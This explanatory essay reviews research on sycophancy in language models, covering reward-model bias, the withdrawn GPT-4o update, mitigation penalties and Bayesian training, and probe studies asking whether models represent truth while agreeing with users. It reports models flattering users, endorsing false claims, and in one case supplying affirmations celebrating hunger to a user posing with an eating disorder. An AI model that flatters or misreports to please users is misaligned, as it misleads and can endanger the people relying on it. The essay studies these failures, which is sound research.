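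Agreement can win most of the comparisons and still get a lower reward on average. Suppose an agreeing answer competes with ten different corrections. Raters prefer it to nine clumsy ones 55% of the time, but prefer it to one excellent correction only 5% of the time. The average difference in score is then

((9 × ln(0.55/0.45)) + ln(0.05/0.95)) / 10 ≈ −0.11

so gentle training would favour correction. Stronger training depends more on the highest-scoring answers, and one exceptionally popular piece of flattery could reverse the result even if most flattery scored badly.

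### Evidence about raters and reward models

Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Meta's Llama 2. Assistants also judged an argument more favourably if the user said he liked it. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet if asked.

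To find out whether human preferences contributed, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons published by Anthropic. All else being equal, people were somewhat more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs. Such a match was one of the best predictors of their choices, but no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

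Sharma and colleagues then used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model with which Anthropic had trained Claude 2. It scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

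Optimizing for this reward model's scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often as reinforcement learning progressed. But when Sharma and colleagues instead generated up to 32 answers and kept the highest-scoring one, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

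Shapira and colleagues explain how the effects could be mixed. For each of a set of questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common, and choosing from a larger number increased it further. On the other questions, it made agreement less common.

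These results concern users who are wrong, but raters might also favour agreement because users are often right. In a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore sorted the claims in three sets of human comparisons by whether they were valid. The table shows how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

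| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and some of it is a preference for agreeing with people who are right. A reward model could still learn from those cases that agreement is good in general. The exception to the weak preference is Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers to their own questions. Voters there strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards are more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. The Chatbot Arena figures fit this conjecture, but the three sets differ in many other ways.

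Developers can also replace human raters with another model that follows written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values they considered likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and asked Claude Opus to write criteria for them. The request didn't mention agreement, but the criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

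They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with criteria that favoured each value or its opposite. Models trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposites. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at six points. For 20 values chosen at random, the direction varied. So a non-human judge can also reward sycophancy, depending on how its instructions define a good answer.

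### When a user's opinion is evidence

It isn't always a fault to give ground when a user disagrees. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a model has a credence of 0.7 in A. A user who is right 60% of the time on such questions says B. If A is correct, there is a 40% chance that he would say this, and if B is correct, a 60% chance. The model's credence in A should therefore become

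(0.7 × 0.4) / ((0.7 × 0.4) + (0.3 × 0.6)) ≈ 0.61

The model should be less sure of A, but A is still the better answer. The model should switch to B only if the user is right more than 70% of the time. If its credence in A fell to 0.3, it would be treating the user as right about 84% of the time.

This assumes that the user's opinion is independent of the model's evidence. If the user got his answer from a web page the model has already taken into account, the model should adjust its confidence less. If he only repeats himself more firmly, he has given the model little new evidence.

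A test that counts every change of answer as sycophancy would therefore misclassify some reasonable changes. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, address this by comparing the effect of the user's opinion with the effect of someone else's. They asked models for the probability of an outcome, such as a negotiation ending in a certain way. In one version of the prompt nobody gave an opinion, in another a named third party expected that outcome, and in the last the user did. If the two people are equally well informed, their opinions should change the model's estimate by the same amount.

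The table gives the average changes in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that something is true and the probability that it is false. Each model stated its probability once per question.

| Model | Change when a third party holds the opinion | Further change when the user holds it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
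| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |

All six further changes were statistically significant, but their sizes varied greatly. A change of 0.08 would move a model from 50% to 52%, while a change of 1.16 would move it from 50% to 76%. GPT-4o mini moved by about 0.40 in total when the user gave an opinion, which would be the right amount if users were correct 60% of the time. Most of that movement also occurred when the opinion came from a third party, so a special tendency to agree with the user can't explain it. The smallest Llama model's answers didn't shift with third parties' opinions but shifted heavily towards users' opinions, which is much harder to defend.

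Atwell and colleagues also measured how far each model's answers departed from Bayes' rule, given the other probabilities the model had stated. The user's opinion increased the error when a model had already overreacted to the evidence, and usually reduced it when the model had underreacted. The first result is almost guaranteed, because moving further from the correct figure increases the error. Because this measure compares every answer with a probability calculated without the user's opinion, it would count the justified fall from 0.7 to 0.61 as a mistake. The comparison with a third party is therefore the better test of sycophancy.

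### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. When one user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, ChatGPT supplied them.

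OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April 2025, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI said the update had combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. But it admitted, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes had weakened the main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

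A small change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main reward and 2 points higher on users' ratings. If the ratings have weight *w* and the main reward has weight 1 − *w*, flattery gains

2*w* − (1 − *w*) = 3*w* − 1

Training favours honesty when the ratings have a weight of 0.3 and flattery when they have a weight of 0.4. (OpenAI's actual weights are not public.)

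OpenAI's usual tests didn't reveal the problem. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company's automated tests and its trials with a sample of users both gave good results. Some expert testers thought the model seemed off, but they had been told to concentrate on tone and style. OpenAI released the model anyway, which it later called "the wrong call", according to FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025). Trials that ask whether users like a model are badly suited to finding this fault, because users may like being flattered.

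After restoring the earlier version, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using feedback. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as seriously as other safety risks when testing, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025). In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised more ways for users to personalise ChatGPT. These could help someone who wants blunt criticism, but a user could also ask for more praise.

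### What agreement does to users

In a study by Sharma and colleagues, crowd-workers tended to prefer answers that explained why a misconception was wrong over answers that endorsed it, but they did so less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Five people judged each pair of answers without looking anything up. They were judging somebody else's mistake, and a person who held the mistaken belief might have found the endorsement more attractive.

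A user may also be worse off after getting an answer he likes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic AI reduces people's prosocial intentions and makes them more dependent on it. A person who has quarrelled with his sister and hears from a model only that he was right may be less inclined to apologise, even if everything the model said was true.

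Agreement also becomes less informative when a model gives it too freely. Like the mechanic who calls every car sound, a model that endorses every plan tells you nothing about yours. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that 14 models agreed inappropriately in 34.2% of cases on average when the user seemed closed to disagreement, and in 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. Suppose half of all plans are sound, and a model endorses all of those and the same percentages of the unsound ones. An endorsed plan then has an 88% chance of being sound if the user welcomes disagreement, but only a 75% chance if he doesn't:

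0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.140) ≈ 88%

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.342) ≈ 75%

People who dislike criticism therefore get the least reliable praise, and are perhaps the least likely to check it. Including a confidence estimate in the model's answer can partly protect them. Atwell and colleagues mention earlier work by Anthony Sicilia and others in which such estimates made users rely less on sycophantic explanations of their own wrong suggestions.

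### Attempts to reduce sycophancy

One remedy is to correct the reward model, since it is part of the problem. Sharma and colleagues used a simple method, placing a request for truthful answers before each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored. They then generated 4,096 answers to each misconception from a model instructed to be sycophantic, and kept the highest-scoring one. The modified reward model selected truthful answers more often than the original, but much less often than an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the original's selections were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for the ideal judge, which could also choose only from the answers the model had written.

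Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a model agrees with a false claim. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common. In the example about lightning, this penalty is 0.41, which exactly cancels the advantage that raters gave to agreeing. The model would still agree 30% of the time, as it did before training, so a developer who wanted less sycophancy would need a larger penalty.

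They did not test this penalty, but they report that Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. The practical difficulty is identifying which of the user's claims are false. A model penalised for all agreement could learn to contradict users who are right.

Atwell and colleagues reward consistency with Bayes' rule, which doesn't require knowing the truth. They tried two methods on Llama 3.2 1B. BayesSFT trains the model to imitate its own most consistent answers, and BayesDPO trains it to prefer the more consistent of two answers. The table again gives changes in log odds, here for when the model stated each probability once.

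| Llama 3.2 1B | Change for a third party's opinion | Further change for the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| After BayesSFT | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| After BayesDPO | 0.29 | 0.41 |

BayesSFT nearly removed the extra influence a user's opinion had over a third party's, but mostly by making the model defer to third parties as well. The total effect of a user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.78 with BayesSFT and to 0.70 with BayesDPO. When Atwell and colleagues instead sampled five answers to each question, BayesDPO reduced this effect from 0.51 to 0.34, but BayesSFT increased it to 0.77. BayesDPO therefore looks more dependable, though the comparison used only one very small model.

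*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) adapts the Bayesian Truth Serum, which scores survey answers higher when they are more common than respondents predicted. The paper treats several answers from one model as if they came from different respondents. It also assumes that sycophancy affects only the answer a model gives, because a model's written reasoning often reaches one conclusion before its final line states the opposite. Testing whether the model still represents the first conclusion as true would require evidence from inside the model.

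### How current models compare

In October 2026 Bhattacharjee and colleagues published results for 14 models. These included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, but not the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra. Each model answered 3,298 messages from invented users whose claims were false, contested or impossible to verify. Another model judged whether the answers agreed inappropriately, and its verdicts matched human ones about 92% of the time. When the models had no other information about the user, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Companies' choices evidently make a large difference, and chatbots need not be sycophantic.

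A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed directly before the message, increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by seven percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. When a long conversation about science and mathematics came between the user's profile and the message, the increase fell to 2.4 points.

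This matters for chatbots that remember their users, since the same remembered information can make an answer more useful or more flattering. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers might summarise profiles differently, or leave them out when a question calls for factual correction. The invented profiles were much tidier than a real chatbot's memory, so the experiment shows how sensitive the models are but doesn't measure how often they mislead real users.

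### Warmth without assent

A model can be warm without agreeing with the user. Suppose a widower tells a chatbot that he has finished his first novel and believes it is ready for publishers, but the plot stops making sense halfway through. The model can acknowledge what it took to write the book, praise the dialogue if it is good, and explain the problem with the plot in a way that helps him fix it. It doesn't need to correct his grief or his pride. But "It's ready" is an assertion, and his wish to hear it doesn't give the model grounds for saying it.

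Claude 2's reward model scored corrections much higher when they explained the mistake, so tact may also make honesty easier to reward. Raters who seem to want agreement may partly be objecting to unhelpful disagreement.

Training language models to be warm can still make them less accurate and more sycophantic, according to a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Lujain Ibrahim and others, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite. A developer who wants a kind model therefore needs to check that it disagrees when it should, and to write criteria that don't define support as validating the user's views.

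What a model should do is less clear if the widower asks only for encouragement. If he is writing for his own pleasure, the model can reasonably talk about what he has done well and not mention the plot. But if he is about to give up his job because he expects the book to sell, he is relying on the model's silence as well as its praise, and it should tell him about the plot.

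## Whether a trained model believes what it is rewarded for saying

Suppose a chatbot trained on users' ratings tells the widower that his novel is ready. A friend who said this might believe it or might be lying to be kind. Whether either description fits the chatbot depends on what training changed inside it and on whether a language model can believe or assert anything at all.

### A cause, but perhaps not a reason

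The demon's victim can think about the threat and decide how to respond. A training reward is normally not in the text a model processes, so the model can't take it into account. Similarly, if someone were paid to slip a belief-inducing pill into your coffee, the payment would help explain your belief, but it wouldn't be your reason for it.

Kelly's test gives the same result, since the model keeps giving the answer after training ends and the scores stop. Rinard rejects that test, but her snowshoer at least thinks about her cold feet before she chooses wool. A reward could still be a normative reason the model is unaware of, as a surprise party might be a reason for you to go somewhere. But the party would be good for you, and it isn't clear that a high score is good for a model. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) makes a similar point about payments.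 Paying a person according to a proper scoring rule can give her an incentive to reveal her credences, but a model can't receive the money and might not care about it if it could.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) take a different view in *Machine Bullshit*, treating AI systems as agents with an "effective intent", meaning the outcomes that a system prioritises. On this view, a model trained on approval might come to aim at pleasing users, and the widower's pleasure could be its reason for praising the novel. Even then, the reason would be his pleasure and not the training reward. Similarly, people eat because they are hungry, not in order to reproduce, even though hunger evolved because eating helped their ancestors to reproduce.

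Incentives can also appear in a prompt, which a model does process. Liang and colleagues told models that they served both a user who wanted honest advice and an institution with interests of its own. Unverified claims rose by about 26 percentage points in GPT-4o mini and 27 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Such a prompt is more like offering someone a commission than training is, but it doesn't settle whether a model can act for a reason.

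### Three readings of a rewarded falsehood

If training has made a model say something false, there are at least three ways to describe the result:

- The model's internal estimate of the truth has shifted, as in a debater who has persuaded himself.
- The estimate is intact and the statement departs from it, as when an estate agent says that a basement is dry and thinks that it floods.
- Nothing in the model deserves the name of belief or assertion.

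The first two readings require an account of what a model's belief would be. Herrmann and Levinstein reject the common objection that a model can't believe anything because its training only taught it to predict words. They reply that a system's goal doesn't settle how the system achieves it. Evolution, for example, selected for reproduction, and people track the truth about many things as a by-product. The same reply applies to a reward for pleasing users, since a model might please them more reliably if it represented what was true.

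Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for a belief-like representation, which a model can meet to varying degrees. The representation should be accurate on questions that the model ought to get right. It should be coherent, so that a model that represents "Paris is in France" as true represents "Paris is not in France" as false. It should be uniform, working the same way for cities as for numbers. And the model should use it to produce its output. They leave open whether any model meets these standards. Betz and Richardson, in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, argue that suitably trained models do hold coherent degrees of belief and can revise them rationally. But they trained their models on specially designed synthetic texts, which differs considerably from how commercial chatbots are trained.

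For the third reading, *ChatGPT is bullshit*, by Hicks, Humphries and Slater, argues that programs like ChatGPT can't be concerned with truth, so their output is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, whether or not it is true. A published correction adds that there are strong reasons to think ChatGPT has no beliefs that it intends to share, and cites an earlier paper by Levinstein and Herrmann. That paper is an odd source for the claim because, although it found that existing methods of detecting beliefs failed, it also argued, according to Herrmann and Levinstein, that the usual grounds for denying that models have beliefs rest on a mistake.

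Whether a model can assert things is a separate question. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI Assertion* that an asserter's outputs must have the function of describing, and that those it deals with must be able to sanction it. Models without fine-tuning fail the first requirement, but models fine-tuned for correctness may meet it. If so, the training reward could help determine whether a model asserts anything, since a reward for pleasing people doesn't obviously give its outputs the function of describing. It is also unclear whether a user's thumbs-down is a sanction or only a measurement.

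Others go further. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, hold that words have literal meaning only when produced with certain intentions, and that models lack these intentions. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, analyses chatbots' speech in terms of make-believe. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) finds that the case for chatbot assertion deserves to be taken seriously but faces weighty objections, and the dispute remains largely unresolved.

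### What a probe can show

Researchers often use a probe to compare a model's statements with its internal estimates. A probe is a small, separate program that learns from labelled examples to predict whether a sentence is true, using the numbers inside the model as it processes that sentence. If the probe succeeds, those numbers carry information that distinguishes the true examples from the false ones.

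The information a probe detects may not be about truth. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts, but whose accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". Researchers can easily add negation to a test, but separating truth from being widely accepted or easy to check online is harder, because nearly every sentence they can confidently label as true has all three properties.

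Sycophantic answers are especially difficult for probes that test whether a model represents a statement as true. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth, including facts, definitions and logic. They scored the probes by how often a true example ranked above a false one, where chance is 0.5. Probes trained on one kind usually worked on the others, but they scored only about 0.55 on answers that the model had changed to match a user who claimed expertise. Probes trained on the changed answers scored above 0.95.

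Ying and colleagues call the changed answers lies, which assumes that the model still represents its first answer as true. If the user's supposed doctorate had shifted the model's estimate, the changed answers would not be lies, and a good truth probe should find nothing. The success of the specially trained probes shows that the model's internal states differ when it gives these answers, but the difference need not be a representation that the answers are false.

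Post-training, the stages of training after a model has learned to imitate text, also seems to matter. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in two base models, which had not been through post-training, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. However, Du (2025) reports in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* that the internal direction associated with truthfulness is highly similar before and after post-training. Both findings can be right, since the representation of ordinary facts could stay the same while the representation of sycophantic answers becomes less like it.

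A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the signal the probe detects. To test that, researchers have to alter the signal and see whether the output changes. When Ying and colleagues pushed a Llama model's internal state along a direction that tracked truth in every subject, the model favoured correct answers slightly less. Pushing it along directions specific to one subject mostly made it favour correct answers more.

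Results also vary between models. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained probes to recognise when a model had given in to the user about a fact, then tested them on cases where it had given in about an opinion. The probes' score, on the same scale, fell from 0.98 to 0.91 in Gemma 3 12B and from 0.91 to 0.61 in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers warn that subtle differences unrelated to sycophancy between their sets of examples may have affected the figures.

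### Before and after preference training

Liang and colleagues compared versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B before and after preference training for users' immediate satisfaction. Each model played an assistant in an imaginary online shop, helping a user who wanted a certain feature, such as 5G. The assistant's private information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or showed neither. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B told the user that the product had the feature.

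| Assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

They estimated the model's "internal belief" by asking it a multiple-choice question and taking the probability that it gave to the first piece of its reply. Their Bullshit Index is then

1 − |*r*|

where *r* is the correlation between these probabilities and what the model claims. The index is 0 if the claims follow the probabilities perfectly, or perfectly reverse them as a consistent liar's would, and 1 if there is no relation. After training it was 0.285 higher. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than confused about it.

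This is good evidence that training for approval can make a model say one thing to customers and another in a quiz. It is weaker evidence about what the model believes, because the quiz answer is also an output, not a reading of the model's internal state. We would trust what a salesman says in private because he has nothing to gain there. A model earns no commission in either setting, so someone who calls the quiz answer its belief needs another argument, perhaps that this answer fits the information better and so better meets the standard of accuracy.

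### Whether the model registers the error

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, searched twelve open models for attention heads that respond to false statements. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Many of the heads that mattered most when a model judged an isolated claim also mattered most when a user asserted something false. Silencing these shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its sycophantic agreement rate from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging facts went from 69% to 70%.

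Pandey infers that models register the error and agree anyway, but limits this claim to signals, not conscious knowledge or intent. The silencing experiment suggests that the signal helps the model resist false claims, but doesn't by itself show that the signal was present when the model agreed. The evidence that silencing doesn't affect factual judgement is also uneven. Qwen3 8B's accuracy was 50% both before and after silencing, which is what guessing would achieve if half the statements were true.

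Changes in training give better evidence that the estimate stays intact. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has the same base as Llama 3.1 70B but newer post-training. It was sycophantic about a tenth as often, but it still had the shared heads. Pandey also trained two smaller models against sycophancy, reducing it by 93% and 46%, and the probes worked about as well as before. So training can change how much a model defers without much changing the signal.

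Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, reached a different conclusion with three models of seven to nine billion parameters. They chose science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but wrongly when the user stated an opinion. They copied internal states from the correct run into the incorrect one, layer by layer, to see where this restored the right answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the opinion began to have an effect around layer 12, and the model retrieved an answer only from layer 17 onwards. The attention heads that retrieve answers then carried the user's wrong answer.

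On this account, the user's opinion changes which answer the model retrieves, rather than making it suppress a right answer it has already settled on. The model still has the knowledge, since disabling a few of the early heads removed most of the sycophancy and hardly affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. But its estimate does seem to shift when the user gives an opinion. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", different heads suppressed the model's original answer and promoted another, which looks more like overriding an estimate.

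The two studies need not conflict, even though both included Gemma 2 9B. Pandey looked for a signal that the user's claim was wrong, while Chen and colleagues traced how the model selected an answer of its own. A model could have the signal Pandey looked for and still retrieve the wrong answer. Neither study shows what happens in the largest commercial models. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that such findings don't establish a general law.

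### How firmly the model held its answer

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured how far a user's claim moves a model separately from how firmly the model held its answer. They used 13 versions of open models, from base models to released ones. Suppose a model's odds favour its own answer over the user's by 20 to 1, a lead of about 3 in log odds. A claim that pushes it by 2 leaves odds of

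20 / *e*² ≈ 2.7 to 1

and the answer stays the same. If the odds had been 3 to 1, the same push would have changed it. Post-training made the typical lead between about two and twenty times larger, so a released model can change its answer less often than its base model without giving the user's claim any less weight.

When the claim came in the same message as the question, every base model gave it some weight, and shifted further toward it when it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. When challenged later in the conversation with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers. The released models abandoned more than half of the answers they held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. This difference between the two settings may explain why Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning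 Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, attribute most sycophancy to post-training, while earlier studies found it in base models.

When a user replied with a different answer, most released models gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as loosely held ones. The exception was Qwen2.5, which gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers. Yao and colleagues call the usual pattern compliance, because a response to evidence should depend on how firmly the model held its answer. That is plausible, but a model that treated every user as nearly infallible would also change almost every answer, and its estimate would have shifted, though by far too much. The tests also cover only single-letter answers to multiple-choice questions, mostly from models of seven or eight billion parameters, and include no models that reason before they answer.

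### Where the objection falls

If the chatbot's estimate has shifted and it now represents the widower's novel as ready, an evidentialist will say that it has a belief its evidence doesn't support. She might allow that his opinion is some evidence and object only to the extra weight. But the model didn't choose its training, so the main complaint is against the developer, who is like someone handing out pills. A pragmatist has little reason to defend the belief either. The approval may benefit the developer, but as Berker says of your sister's belief in your trustworthiness, nobody can have a reason to believe something on another's behalf. If the widower gives up his job because of the praise, moral considerations also count against the belief.

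Suppose instead that the chatbot estimates that the plot fails but praises the novel anyway. Evidentialists then have no objection to its belief, and the two sides can agree about the statement. If the model can assert things, it has broken any norm that requires truth, knowledge or good grounds. The developer is still responsible for rewarding the praise, as the seller is for paying the mechanic. This fault would be the easiest to detect, since a monitor could in principle compare the statement with the signal inside the model.

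If models have no beliefs and make no assertions, the debate about reasons for belief doesn't apply to them, but the widower still has a complaint. Butlin and Viebahn consider whether people can use AI to make proxy assertions, which are assertions made on their behalf. A shop that sets up a chatbot to answer questions about its phones is plausibly telling customers whatever the chatbot tells them. It is harder to say that a developer has asserted anything about a novel that none of its staff has seen. The chatbot may then be more like an instrument, a comparison that Mallory also finds useful. A manufacturer that adjusted its thermometers to show the temperatures customers hoped for would be seriously at fault, even though a thermometer cannot lie.

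A user can assess the statement without knowing which description is right. Suppose half the products in the imaginary shop have the feature and the assistant's information is always complete. When Llama 3 8B says that a product has it, the probability that this is true is

Before training: 0.875 / (0.875 + 0.118) ≈ 88%

After training: 0.978 / (0.978 + 0.679) ≈ 59%

The customer had a 50% chance of being right before he asked, so the trained assistant's answer helps him very little, whatever the assistant believes.
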